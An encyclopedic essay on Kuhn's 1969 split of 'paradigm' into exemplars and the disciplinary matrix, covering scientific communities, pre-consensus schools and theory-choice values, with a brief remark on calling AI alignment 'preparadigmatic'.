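# Kuhn's exemplars and the disciplinary matrix, and how far they apply to AI alignment

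## How Kuhn came to split the word "paradigm" in two

In the philosophy of science, a disciplinary matrix is the whole set of commitments that a scientific group shares, and an exemplar is a concrete solved problem that the group uses as a model for solving others. Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), an American physicist who became a historian and then a philosopher of science, introduced both terms in 1969 to replace a single word, "paradigm". He had popularised that word in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962), where he used it in both senses. Researchers who call AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend) "preparadigmatic" have borrowed the word, and their claim depends a good deal on which sense they mean.

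### The vocabulary of *Structure*

*Structure*, as most people call the book, is about how sciences change. Kuhn thought the older view of this fitted only part of the historical record. On that view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* describes it, science grows by adding new truths to old ones or by getting closer to the truth, occasionally correcting mistakes.

In normal science, researchers take the foundations of their field for granted and solve puzzles within them. A puzzle is a problem that the group expects to be solvable by its accepted means. As with a crossword, the solver assumes that there is an answer, and if she fails to find it, the fault is probably hers. This work steadily accumulates results. It does not aim at surprises, and in the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries* Kuhn says that successful normal science finds none.

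An anomaly is a result that violates what the accepted framework led researchers to expect. Researchers resolve most anomalies by ordinary means or set them aside. A crisis begins when they can no longer do this with the important ones and widely lose confidence in the framework. A revolution is the replacement of the framework by a rival. It is not cumulative, because the new framework must deal with most of the troublesome puzzles but may leave unexplained some things that the old one explained. Kuhn called the science before and after a revolution incommensurable, meaning that there is no neutral language or common standard for comparing the two point by point. This rules out only some kinds of comparison. In the chapter *Revolutions as Changes of World View*, he says only that the new research world will seem incommensurable with the old one "here and there".

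The history of astronomy shows the whole cycle. Kuhn had examined it in an earlier book, *The Copernican Revolution* (1957), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* summarises at length. Ptolemy's second-century scheme put the earth at the centre and gave astronomers the task of computing the planets' positions, which occupied them for well over a thousand years. The predictions never quite fitted, and the corrections were ad hoc. By the sixteenth century, the need to reform the calendar had helped make this old problem acute. In 1543 Copernicus responded by making the earth a planet that goes round the sun. His predictions were no more accurate than Ptolemy's, but his arrangement was simpler and did without some of the ad hoc devices. At first most astronomers accepted his mathematics and ignored or rejected his cosmology. Kepler, working from Tycho Brahe's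 observations, solved the problem of planetary motion, and Newton's mechanics completed the change and supplied physicists with puzzles for generations. The case also helps illustrate incommensurability. To a follower of Ptolemy, a planet was one of the bodies that wander across the sky as seen from a stationary earth, so "the earth is a planet" must have sounded more like nonsense than like a false report.

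Kuhn denied that working scientists reject a theory over one reproducible anomaly, as Karl Popper, whose account of science was the main rival to Kuhn's, held that they should. If so, something must keep a group of researchers on the same foundations for decades, despite failures that a stricter logic would count against those foundations, and Kuhn called this a "paradigm".

### A question about agreement

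Kuhn arrived at the word "paradigm" late. He had been thinking about scientific revolutions since 1949, and he spent the academic year 1958–59 at a research centre in Stanford, California, mostly among social scientists. In the preface to *Structure*, he recalls being struck by how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. He doubted that physicists or chemists had firmer answers to such questions, yet physicists and chemists hardly ever argued about them.

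The traditional explanation would be that natural scientists share a method, a body of rules that settles what counts as a good problem and a good solution. Mayoral (2024), in *Pasos hacia la revolución*, traces how Kuhn moved away from that explanation in the unpublished drafts among his papers at MIT. Kuhn first called the thing that a revolution replaces a "scientific ideology". He then tried "consensus", which he defined by behaviour. A community has consensus if its members almost always accept one another's problems as real problems, and normally criticise one another's solutions only in ways that the author would find relevant. He was tempted to add that they must also be unanimous about methods, but took it back, noting that two geologists may agree that a particular statement has no content and still disagree about what having content is. Members of a mature science feel that a piece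 of work is relevant, but they would give different lists of what relevance requires.

Kuhn still had to explain the feeling itself, and he used paradigms to do so. If everyone in a field has learned from the same solved problems, they can judge a new problem or solution by its likeness to those, and their judgments can agree even though they have never settled on a rule. In the drafts the word appears at first mostly as an adjective, in phrases about paradigmatic problems and solutions, and only gradually becomes a noun with its own role in the theory. Within a couple of years Kuhn had replaced "consensus" with "paradigm". Mayoral concludes that paradigms solved one specific problem in a theory that had existed for a decade without them. The surviving drafts of the chapter are undated, so the order of events is partly reconstructed, but it agrees with Kuhn's 1969 statement that shared examples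 first led him to choose the word.

Kuhn finished a first complete draft on 11 September 1960 and had a version for colleagues in 1961, but the idea had probably not yet reached its final shape. Hoyningen-Huene (2015), in *Kuhn's development before and after structure*, compared the penultimate draft with the printed book and noted that the draft lacked the influence of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that people use a word like "game" perfectly well although no single feature is common to all games. In print that influence is plainest in the fifth chapter, "The Priority of Paradigms", where Kuhn argues that scientists can recognise the same paradigm without agreeing on any set of rules drawn from it. So the argument, at least in its published form, looks like a product of the last revision. The book still shows signs of that change, because the chapter just before, on puzzle-solving,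 describes scientists' commitments as "rules", in a sense loose enough to cover any established preconception, and Kuhn then argues that paradigms come before rules.

### Twenty-two senses

In the preface Kuhn defines paradigms as "universally recognized scientific achievements that for a time provide model problems and solutions". This narrow sense answers the question about agreement. But an astronomer who takes Newton's treatment of planetary orbits as a model also takes on his laws, his mathematics, a view of what forces are and a standard of accuracy, and it was easy for Kuhn to go from using the word for the solved problem to using it for all of these together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a similar widening to a paper on dogma in science that he wrote shortly before the book, in which paradigms include concepts, experimental techniques and even the natural entities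 that a community believes in. In *Structure* itself, Kuhn treats both Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions and the *Almagest*, the treatise that contains them, as paradigms.

Margaret Masterman, a philosopher and computational linguist in Cambridge, counted the senses in which Kuhn's book used "paradigm". She contributed to an international colloquium at Bedford College, London, in 1965, where the organisers had planned a debate between Kuhn and his Berkeley colleague Paul Feyerabend. Feyerabend fell ill, so the speakers discussed Kuhn's book instead. Masterman's paper came out in 1970 in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a volume from the colloquium. It is usually cited for twenty-one senses, though Kuhn, citing the same paper, says at least twenty-two. The difference matters little, since he put most of the variety down to inconsistent style. For example, the book calls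 Newton's laws a paradigm in one place, parts of a paradigm in another, and paradigmatic in a third. Kuhn considered Masterman a sympathetic reader who, like him, thought the word named what was philosophically central in the book.

In an interview printed at the end of the doctoral thesis *Kuhn's Harvard and the Resolution of a Historicist Scientific Era*, Basafa (2025) asked Hoyningen-Huene, who had worked closely with Kuhn, why Kuhn was sometimes so vague. Hoyningen-Huene answered that vagueness was often Kuhn's "temporary state of clarity", meaning that Kuhn sensed something must be so before he could spell it out. His example was incommensurability, but the remark seems to fit "paradigm" at least as well, and it is a kinder explanation of that word's vagueness than bad editing.

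Other critics worried less about the word's many senses than about the relativism it seemed to permit. Dudley Shapere's 1964 review stressed this relativism and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, set the context for much of the later discussion. Philosophers of the time took rationality to require following rules, whether of logic or of scientific method. Because Kuhn said that scientists do not reach their decisions by rules, critics took him to be saying, in effect, that science is irrational.

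The claim that paradigms take the place of rules is more alarming if a paradigm is an entire outlook, because it then suggests that scientists judge everything by a creed they have never examined. If a paradigm is a worked problem, the claim is that they judge new work by its likeness to good earlier work, which still needs a defence. Kuhn wrote in 1969 that what he had said about paradigms in this second sense, as solved problems, was the main source of the accusation that he made science subjective and irrational. He answered that the knowledge scientists gain from shared examples is systematic, tested over time and in some sense open to correction, even though nobody can restate it as rules without changing it. Separating the two senses does not prove him right, but it clarifies what a critic would have to refute.

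### The separation of 1969

Kuhn split the term in a postscript to *Structure*. He thought that two very different uses of "paradigm" would remain once an editor had removed the stylistic slips. In the wide use, it means the "entire constellation of beliefs, values, techniques, and so on" that the members of a community share. Kuhn proposed calling this a "disciplinary matrix". It is "disciplinary" because the practitioners of one discipline hold it jointly, and a "matrix" because it consists of ordered elements of various sorts. Scientists would say that they share a theory, and Kuhn would have been glad to use that word, but philosophers of science had given it too narrow a meaning. He discusses four components, without claiming that the list is complete: symbolic generalizations, models, values and exemplars.

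The last of these, the exemplar, is what "paradigm" means in the narrow sense. Exemplars are "concrete puzzle-solutions which, employed as models or examples, can replace explicit rules" when scientists work on the remaining puzzles. Kuhn still thought "paradigm" was the right word for them and gave it up only because other people had come to use it for so many other things.

Kuhn's narrow sense of "paradigm", the exemplar, is one element of his wide sense, the disciplinary matrix. For physicists, the orbit of a planet, worked through as a problem in mechanics, is an exemplar. Their matrix consists of that problem, others like it, and everything else they share as physicists. Kuhn called the wide sense sociological and used it to explain why the members of a group communicate so easily and agree so often in their professional judgments. He considered the narrow sense philosophically deeper.

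Kuhn described the shared example as the central element of the "most novel and least understood aspect of this book". Bird (2012), in *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?*, agrees that the idea was novel and thinks that understanding of it had improved only a little in forty years. By contrast, Kuhn later abandoned the disciplinary matrix.

Kuhn set out the new account in two texts, the Postscript to *Structure* and the essay "Second Thoughts on Paradigms". He first prepared the Postscript at the suggestion of his former student Shigeru Nakayama, for Nakayama's Japanese translation of the book, and it appeared in English with the second edition in 1970. He changed little else in that edition, correcting misprints and two faulty passages. In the Postscript he cites the essay as in press and due in 1970 or 1971, but the volume he wrote it for, Frederick Suppe's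 *The Structure of Scientific Theories*, did not come out until 1974. Despite its later date, the essay is therefore better read as a companion to the Postscript than as a further stage in Kuhn's thinking. The two overlap a good deal. Both contain a chain of examples that runs from Galileo's inclined plane to water flowing out of a tank, partly in the same words, and Kuhn refers readers of the Postscript to the essay for information about a computer program he was using to study learned judgments of likeness.

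Kuhn added that if he were rewriting *Structure*, he would begin with scientific communities instead of paradigms to avoid a circular definition. He had defined a paradigm as what a scientific community shares, and a scientific community as the people who share a paradigm.

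## Scientific communities and the schools that precede consensus

The members of a scientific community share something that outsiders lack, and sharing it does a lot to make them a community. In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, Kuhn stood by both claims as empirical generalisations, but admitted that in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* they also work as circular definitions of "paradigm" and "scientific community", with "at least a few vicious consequences". For example, a historian might claim that the chemists of some period shared a paradigm, and a critic might find a chemist who rejected it. If sharing the paradigm is what makes someone a member, the historian can exclude that chemist from the community, and no evidence could count against the claim.

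Kuhn's solution was for the historian to identify the group first, without referring to paradigms, and then study how its members behave to discover what they share. In the Postscript, Kuhn describes such a group as the practitioners of one specialty. They have had similar educations, read the same technical literature and drawn much the same lessons from it. Both they and outsiders see them as the people responsible for certain goals, including training their successors. They communicate easily with one another and mostly agree in their professional judgments. Communication with other groups is harder, and persisting with it may reveal disagreements that nobody had suspected.

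### Finding the group

Communities of this sort exist at several levels. The largest consists of all natural scientists, and physicists, chemists, astronomers and zoologists form communities at the level just below. Except at the fringes, it is easy to tell who belongs to these groups by the subject of a person's highest degree, the professional societies she belongs to and the journals she reads. One can identify smaller groups, such as organic chemists or radio astronomers, from similar evidence.

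Smaller communities are harder to identify. Kuhn's example is the phage group, biologists who studied heredity using viruses that infect bacteria and later became famous for helping to found molecular biology. To identify the group before it was famous, Kuhn says, an outsider would have to find out who attended summer institutes and special conferences, who received drafts before publication and, above all, who communicated with whom, formally or informally, as letters and citations can reveal. The Postscript cites early attempts at this, including a 1968 paper on the phage group by the sociologist Nicholas Mullins and M. M. Kessler's work on bibliographic coupling, which links two papers when both cite the same earlier one. Kuhn expected such methods to succeed but presented no results from them. He relied instead on the rough idea of a community that most scientists already have, so in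 1969 this repair to his account was still incomplete.

He expected the search to yield groups of perhaps a hundred people, sometimes significantly fewer, with the ablest scientists belonging to several. Derek Price, whose studies of scientific networks Kuhn cites, also put the average specialty at about a hundred scientists. Wray (2009), in *Rethinking the size of scientific specialties*, argued that Price's estimate was flawed. According to De Visscher (2013), in *A new Price's estimate on the size of scientific specialties*, Price had assumed a hundred articles per career, whereas Wray started from an average of only 3.5 and arrived at 250 to 600 scientists. De Visscher objects that this does not fit Price's further idea that a specialty fills about 10,000 articles, unless one adds an ad hoc assumption. (Six hundred scientists at 3.5 articles each would write only 2,100.)

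Kuhn's argument can hold for any of these figures, but the order of magnitude matters because it affects what counts as a revolution. Kuhn described a revolution as a certain kind of reconstruction of a group's commitments. The group may have fewer than twenty-five people, and the change need not seem revolutionary to anyone outside it. He was replying to some readers of *Structure* who had concluded that he was interested only in upheavals like those of Copernicus or Darwin. The trouble that leads to a revolution may also begin outside the group, as when one specialty has to absorb an instrument like the electron microscope, or laws like Maxwell's, that another specialty developed.

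### What a group has to agree about

In *Structure*, Kuhn often wrote as though "heat", "electricity" and "physical optics" must name communities because they name subjects. Historians repeatedly told him this was wrong. A physics community did not exist until the middle of the nineteenth century, when parts of two older communities, mathematics and natural philosophy, merged. For long periods, the study of heat did not belong to any single community. Kuhn later said that a paradigm governs, in the first instance, a group of practitioners rather than a subject matter. A historian looking for a revolution must therefore first identify the community that would have undergone it.

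Some critics thought Kuhn had greatly exaggerated how far scientists agree, and pointed to the theory of matter, which scientists had disputed until fairly recently. Kuhn accepted that they had disputed it but denied that this was a counterexample. He argued that until about 1920 no scientific community had the theory of matter as its subject. Many groups of specialists used theories of matter as tools, and members of different groups sometimes chose different theories and criticised one another's choices.

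Even members of one community may not need to agree about the nature of matter. "The need for agreement", Kuhn writes, "depends on what it is the community does." Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century had acquired several of their basic tools through John Dalton's atomic theory. These included the law of constant proportion, by which a given compound always contains its elements in the same ratio by weight, and the combining weights, the relative amounts in which elements react. They also included the law of multiple proportion, which covers elements that form more than one compound. For example, a fixed weight of carbon combines with exactly twice as much oxygen in carbon dioxide as in carbon monoxide. Chemists could use all of these tools and still disagree, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist.

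A footnote in the 1962 text describes a similar case. Benjamin Franklin had treated electricity as a single fluid, and in 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two. Electricians disagreed for many years, but they soon decided that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both sides went on using the rest of the theory.

I find it hard to fault either example, since in both it is clear what the work required.

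The principle behind them is easier to abuse, because a defender of Kuhn could dismiss any dispute, once discovered, as irrelevant to the group's work. To test the principle, someone would have to specify what the work requires before looking at what the members dispute, and Kuhn offers no general way of doing that.

### Schools have paradigms too

Kuhn calls communities that approach the same subject from incompatible viewpoints "schools". They are rare in developed sciences, where their competition usually ends quickly, but are the norm early in a field's history. Before Newton, some writers on optics took light to be particles that bodies give off. Others took it to be a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and still others an interaction of the medium with something the eye emits. Each school concentrated on the phenomena its own theory explained best, and dealt with the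 rest by ad hoc additions or left them for later. Every author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and often wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature.

Electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century was in a similar state, with almost as many views of its nature as there were important experimenters. One group thought that attraction and the generation of charge by friction were fundamental, and explained repulsion as a sort of mechanical rebound. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally fundamental. Both groups had difficulty explaining conduction. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, but had difficulty explaining attraction and repulsion. Several members of this group tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge that at least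 two investigators developed independently in the early 1740s. Franklin's explanation of the jar was the most effective argument for his theory, which won over the field even though it never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Electricians could then stop arguing about first principles. They built special equipment and studied selected phenomena in far more detail.

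In the 1969 Postscript, Kuhn says that all scientific communities, including the schools of what he had called the "pre-paradigm" period, share the kinds of elements he had collected under the word "paradigm". The nature of the paradigm changes at maturity, and only then can a group do normal science. The 1962 chapter can be read as saying that electricians had no paradigm before Franklin and had one afterwards, but even there Kuhn remarks that the fluid theory did for its own subgroup what Franklin's paradigm later did for electricians in general. In the preface he says that each of the competing schools is guided by "something much like a paradigm". People who call a field such as AI alignment "preparadigmatic" because it contains several camps with different assumptions are therefore using a vocabulary that Kuhn later revised.

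Schools also pose a problem for Kuhn's method of identifying the group before examining its theories. By his own account, most of the early electricians read one another's works. A historian who mapped their reading and correspondence might well find a single community, and could divide it into schools only by examining their theories. Kuhn could reply that agreement in professional judgment is visible in behaviour, such as whose problems people take up. That may be enough for a modern specialty with a large literature, but it is less promising for a handful of experimenters, each with their own theory.

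### Three marks of a mature paradigm

In Kuhn's account, a mature science has the kind of paradigm that identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution, and guarantees that a really clever practitioner will succeed. He does not develop these three marks further, but each suggests a test.

One could test for the first mark by asking the members of a field separately which open problems are hard and worth solving, then comparing their lists. Writers on optics before Newton would have given differing lists, because there was no standard set of phenomena that all of them felt obliged to explain. The second mark is that a newcomer who has studied the field's existing solutions should have some idea of how to begin on a problem that nobody has solved.

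The word "guarantees" in the third mark is too strong if taken literally, since Kuhn thought that some puzzles defeat everyone and end in a crisis. A weaker version is that able members usually succeed, and that when one fails, colleagues blame her and not the tools. In a passage that the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom quotes in *Beyond Kuhn*, Kuhn says that people without this assurance, the practitioners of what he calls the "proto-sciences", must look for weak spots in the current theory and try to build alternatives around them. If the ablest people in a field spend most of their time that way, its paradigm probably lacks the third mark.

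Institutions are a less reliable sign that a field has a paradigm. In *Structure*, Kuhn links a group's first acceptance of a single paradigm with the founding of specialist journals and societies and a claim to a place in the curriculum. But he makes an exception for medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet an outside need, and he notes that by his own time these marks of specialisation had become prestigious in themselves.

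### Whether the distinction survives

The second edition, which Alan Musgrave reviewed in *Kuhn's second thoughts* (1971), dropped the first edition's simple contrast between fields with and without a paradigm. A critic can object that little has replaced it. In 1962, the arrival of a paradigm explained why a field began to do normal science. In the 1969 account, every field has a paradigm, and mature fields have the kind that makes normal science possible. This seems circular, because it identifies that kind of paradigm only by the effect it is supposed to explain.

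The three marks meet part of this objection, because a historian can check for them, and separately for a fall in the number of schools, without first deciding whether the field is mature. *Structure* also offers the beginnings of an explanation. The achievements that founded lasting traditions were impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Still, this is weaker than what Kuhn seemed to offer in 1962. The marks are matters of degree, and a single school might have the first two among its own members, as the fluid theorists perhaps did when they tried to bottle electricity, so it is unclear how much of each mark a field needs to count as mature.

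Rowbottom thinks Kuhn's whole picture should be a matter of degree. Kuhn allows that a disciplinary matrix can exist in several versions, but never explains how to tell two versions of one matrix from two different matrices. Asking practitioners will not settle the question, because Kuhn also says that there may still be a paradigm in a crisis even though few of them agree on what it is. Similarity does not help much either, since it has no critical point at which one more change produces a new matrix. Rowbottom argues that without such a point, normal science and the looser research of a crisis lie on a continuum.

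Rowbottom proposes that scientists can work with partial disciplinary matrices, in which some of the usual components are missing or thin. A group might share values, methods and general beliefs about the world but no theory. Astronomers could agree on how to classify the brightness of celestial bodies, for example, without agreeing on what those bodies are. A group might also share few exemplars while its subgroups have many of their own. Partial matrices can also overlap. Rowbottom imagines two theories of springs in which force is proportional to displacement, F = −kx. In one, as in Hooke's law, the constant k differs from spring to spring, and in the other it is the same for all springs. The theories conflict, but their supporters would solve many puzzles in much the same way.

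Rowbottom's scheme describes the early electricians rather well. They all drew on the mechanical philosophy of the time, which explained things by particles in motion, and they read one another, but according to Kuhn their theories had only a family resemblance. On Rowbottom's scheme, their matrices overlapped a little before Franklin and a great deal after him, and we need not decide when they first had a paradigm. But his main purpose is to recommend a way of working. If scientists keep several partial matrices in use, they can explore more approaches at once, and they can replace one component while holding others fixed, without waiting for a crisis. He suggests only in passing that real sciences may already work like this.

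Kuhn's position has more room for this than Rowbottom allows. The chemists who shared combining weights but disagreed about atoms had, in effect, a partial matrix, and Kuhn counted them as a single community. Rowbottom says that Kuhn accepts two matrices in one area only in a crisis, but in the preface to *Structure* Kuhn grants that two paradigms can coexist peacefully in a mature field, though he thinks this is rare. A historian who identifies the group first can also list what its members share, component by component, without settling how many matrices it has.

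Kuhn and Rowbottom differ more seriously over whether a field needs commitment to one set of foundations. Kuhn thought that scientists reach their most detailed and precise results only when they can take the foundations for granted. Rowbottom replies by imagining scientists whose captors force them to work within a matrix they think is wrong. They could still solve its puzzles, which shows that scientists don't need to believe in a matrix to work within it. But the captors also make everyone work from the same foundations, and that may be the most important part of Kuhn's claim. Rowbottom's other example is a small band of dissidents who reject the dominant matrix and outperform its users. It has a similar weakness if the dissidents share a matrix of their own, which he allows is possible.

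History could in principle help decide between them. Rowbottom suggests picking mature fields and years at random, such as atomic theory in 1910 or biomechanics in 1970, and asking how often they were in crisis-free normal science. As he says, nobody knows what the proportion would be, and historians would disagree about how to classify some of the cases.

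## Shared formulas, models and values

Three components of the disciplinary matrix (symbolic generalizations, models and values) cover topics that philosophers of science discussed long before Kuhn. His claims about how scientists use these components are less familiar.

### Formulas that are partly definitions

A symbolic generalization is a formula or lawlike sentence that the members of a group use without dispute. Examples are Newton's second law, f = ma, and Ohm's law, I = V/R, where I is the current through a conductor, V is the voltage across it and R is its resistance. A sentence such as "all cells come from cells" also counts, because it is easy to put into symbols.

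These expressions let scientists use logic and mathematics. Kuhn thought that a science generally becomes more powerful as it acquires more of them, though taxonomy seems possible with few or perhaps none.

A group can share a formula while agreeing on little else. Kuhn says in "Second Thoughts on Paradigms" that if a group is committed to f = ma, it strictly follows only that nobody will object when a colleague writes down the symbols, manipulates them by the usual rules and presents the result. The members could still disagree about what counts as a force. In practice they mostly agree about that too. The formula alone cannot explain this agreement, especially as its exact form changes from one problem to the next, so Kuhn uses exemplars to explain it.

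Many formulas also work partly as laws and partly as definitions. The Joule-Lenz law, H = RI², gives the heat H that a current produces in a conductor. When physicists discovered it, they already knew what heat, resistance and current were, so the law simply added to what they knew about all three. But they had to redefine "current" and "resistance" to accept Ohm's law. According to Kuhn, Ohm's law could not have been right if those words had kept their old meanings, which is why physicists strenuously opposed it but not the Joule-Lenz law.

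Whether a formula is a law or a definition matters when a measurement disagrees with it, because scientists can correct a law bit by bit, but no measurement can show that a definition is false. Kuhn's example is a philosopher who wants to write down what a group of physicists means by "resistance". If he defines it as voltage divided by current, V/I, Ohm's law is true by definition. If he defines it as the result of a measurement with a Wheatstone bridge, a circuit that finds an unknown resistance by balancing it against known ones, Ohm's law is a claim about nature that could turn out to be false. Both definitions may fit everything the group has done so far.

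Suppose an experimenter in the group applies higher voltages than anyone before her and finds that the ratio of voltage to current gradually changes. To add numbers to Kuhn's example, say a coil has always carried 1 ampere at 10 volts, so its resistance is 10 ohms on either definition, but at 100 volts it carries 8 amperes instead of 10. If resistance means V/I, the coil's resistance has risen to 12.5 ohms, Ohm's law still holds, and her colleagues would look for what changes the resistance. If resistance means the bridge measurement, it is still 10 ohms, she has found a deviation from the law, and her colleagues would look for the law's limits.

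Kuhn's example requires the bridge measurement to be made at ordinary voltages, though he doesn't say so. A bridge in effect compares the coil's ratio of voltage to current with those of the known resistors, so with 100 volts across the coil and known resistors that behave normally, it would also give 12.5 ohms. The omission doesn't undermine his point. The group's past work could not settle which definition was right, because the group had never needed to choose.

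Physics courses now often avoid the problem by defining resistance as V/I and using the name "Ohm's law" for the claim that, in many materials, this ratio stays constant when the voltage changes. This fits Kuhn's remark that the balance between law and definition shifts over time.

Kuhn suspected that in every revolution scientists abandon some generalization that had been partly true by definition. His best case is the change from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's. For bodies moving much slower than light, Einstein's equations reduce to ones that look just like Newton's. But mass is always conserved in Newton's theory, while in Einstein's it can be converted to and from energy, so Kuhn denied that anyone had derived Newton's laws from Einstein's. This is good evidence for one revolution, but Kuhn didn't show that the claim holds for all of them.

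### Models and what counts as an explanation

Kuhn uses "model" to mean a picture or analogy that a group uses to think about its subject. Some models are only useful comparisons. Physicists may treat an electric circuit as a steady flow of liquid, or the molecules of a gas as tiny billiard balls moving at random, without believing this literally. Others are beliefs about what exists, for example that heat is the kinetic energy of a body's parts, or that everything we perceive results from atoms moving in empty space. In 1962 Kuhn called these beliefs "metaphysical paradigms". By 1969 he thought that they and the useful comparisons had similar functions. Both provide analogies that the group may use, and so help to determine what it accepts as an explanation, which unsolved puzzles it recognises and how important it thinks each one is.

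His fullest evidence comes from the seventeenth century. After about 1630, largely under Descartes's influence, most physical scientists assumed that the world consists of tiny particles, and that a good explanation must refer to their size, shape, position and motion. It now seemed empty to say that a stone falls because of its "nature". Molière made fun of a doctor who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power, and many scientists preferred to say that the opium's round particles soothed the nerves. The model also led them to study collisions, since particles could affect one another only by contact. Descartes, Huygens, Wren and Wallis worked on this, and Newton built their results into his laws of motion.

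But Newton also proposed that every piece of matter attracts every other across empty space, which by the standards of the particle model was no better than the stone's "nature". Some scientists rejected his theory for this reason, and others, including Newton, looked for a mechanical cause of gravity. By the middle of the eighteenth century almost everyone had given up the search and accepted attraction as a basic property of matter. According to Kuhn, this changed what scientists noticed in other fields. Electricians could now study electrical action at a distance in its own right, and so recognised charging by induction, in which a charged body affects a nearby conductor without touching it. Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar depended on this.

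The episode supports Kuhn's claim that a change of model can change both the standards of explanation and the experiments that follow. It also complicates his statement that the parts of a matrix "form a whole and function together". Scientists needed Newton's *Principia* but could not make it fit the particle model, so they kept the book and relaxed the model. This looks much like Rowbottom's proposal that scientists can replace one component and hold the others fixed, although the change took more than half a century.

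Kuhn denied that such changes raise the standards of science. Chemists before Lavoisier thought they ought to explain why some substances are acidic and others metallic. For much of the nineteenth century, chemists did not count a failure to explain such qualities against a theory, but in the twentieth century quantum mechanics led them to take up the task again. This shows that scientists may drop a legitimate question and later return to it, but their standards for an answer can still be higher the second time. A modern chemist's explanation of a substance's colour has to pass much more precise tests than any eighteenth-century explanation did.

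A group can sometimes do without a shared model altogether, as the chemists who disagreed about atoms did.

### Values and how scientists apply them

Values, the standards by which scientists judge their work, are usually more widely shared across communities than formulas or models, and they do much to make natural scientists feel part of one community. Kuhn thought that the most deeply held values concern predictions, which should be accurate and preferably quantitative. A theory should, above all, allow scientists to formulate and solve puzzles. Scientists may also hold that their work should be socially useful, or that it need not be.

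In the Postscript, Kuhn considers values especially important when a group has to recognise a crisis or choose between theories, but members who share a value may apply it differently at such times. His example is the old quantum theory of the first quarter of the twentieth century, which combined classical physics with rules that contradicted it. In Niels Bohr's model of the atom, an electron could circle the nucleus without radiating energy, which is impossible in classical theory. Einstein found the inconsistency insupportable and thought it made normal science impossible, while Bohr and others thought normal research would probably resolve it. The theory also brought values into conflict, because it could be more accurate than a rival but less consistent or plausible.

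Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, a lecture of 1973, lists five criteria of a good theory, again without claiming that the list is complete:

- **Accuracy:** what follows from the theory agrees with existing experiments and observations.
- **Consistency:** the theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories about related matters.
- **Scope:** its consequences extend well beyond what it was first meant to explain.
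- **Simplicity:** it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- **Fruitfulness:** it leads scientists to new phenomena or to relationships that they had not noticed.

All five values are traditional, and Kuhn agreed with the traditional view that they are vital, but he argued that each is imprecise and that they often conflict. Accuracy could not settle the choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus at first, because the Copernican system became more accurate only when Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, since the physics of the time explained falling stones and water pumps by assuming that the earth stands still. Which system was simpler depended on the question. Computing a planet's position took about as much work in either, but to explain the general pattern of the planets' motions, such as their occasional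 backward movement, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. This mattered a great deal to Kepler and Galileo, though an astronomer whose job was to compute positions had less reason to care.

Even accuracy does not always favor one theory over its rival. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions. The older theory, in which burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston, could explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which success mattered more, and none of the five criteria settled that question.

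### Whether disagreement is useful

Critics accused Kuhn of glorifying subjectivity, because on his account two scientists can share all the same standards and still choose different theories. He replied in the Postscript that shared values affect what a group does even when its members apply them differently. He gave the example of painting, which varied from painter to painter when they valued faithful representation but still changed drastically when they abandoned that value.

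He also argued that the variation may be useful. Scientists resolve most anomalies by ordinary means, and most new theories are wrong. Science would stop if every member of a group treated every anomaly as a crisis or took up every new theory, but there would be few or no revolutions if nobody ever did. When members judge differently, the group spreads its risks, because a few take the risky course while the rest carry on.

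This is plausible, but it shows only that both extremes are bad. Kuhn gives no reason to think that differences of personality and biography produce anything like the right amount of variation. A group whose members have all had the same training might well produce too little. The argument is also a better defense of the group than of its members. It may have been good for physics that Einstein and Bohr disagreed about the old quantum theory, but it doesn't follow that either had good reasons for his own judgment.

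*Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to the word "values" because it makes the criteria sound freely chosen, as though two people could hold opposite ones and neither be mistaken. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, argues that Kuhn's values have no epistemological grounding and so provide only a minimal sense of objectivity. He wants norms that are reliable means of arriving at the truth. Kuhn partly answers this by saying that when values conflict, the main criterion for most scientists is the demonstrated ability to set up and solve puzzles, and that later theories are generally better at this than earlier ones. But he does not think we can make sense of a theory's matching what is "really there", so his answer will not satisfy anyone who, like Sankey, wants a connection with truth.

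The philosopher Samir Okasha has raised a more technical problem, using a theorem about voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining several people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Okasha treats the criteria for choosing a theory as the voters. Suppose that the ranking of three theories is A, B, C by accuracy, B, C, A by simplicity, and C, A, B by scope. Then A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so a majority vote gives no best theory. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* explains that Okasha's conclusion is stronger than Kuhn's, because it means that the criteria cannot determine a choice at all. The paper's reply relies on what Kuhn says about the subjective part of theory choice. The theorem is also less threatening to Kuhn's own examples, most of which involve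 only two theories, and it assumes that a criterion can only rank theories, not measure how much better one is than another.

### An unfinished list

Kuhn says that both of his lists of components are incomplete. In "Second Thoughts" he names only symbolic generalizations, models and exemplars, which he picks out as central to how a group acquires knowledge. He leaves out values and doesn't discuss models again after introducing them. He wrote the two texts at about the same time, so the lists probably differ because the texts had different purposes, not because he changed his mind.

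Because the list is open-ended, critics can complain that a defender of Kuhn can always add another component to explain whatever a group does. But any proposed component has to help explain the group's easy communication and its agreement in professional judgments, and a historian can check whether it does, which partly guards against this. Values fit this test awkwardly because, although they help explain why scientists agree that accuracy matters, Kuhn's most interesting claims about them concern disagreement.

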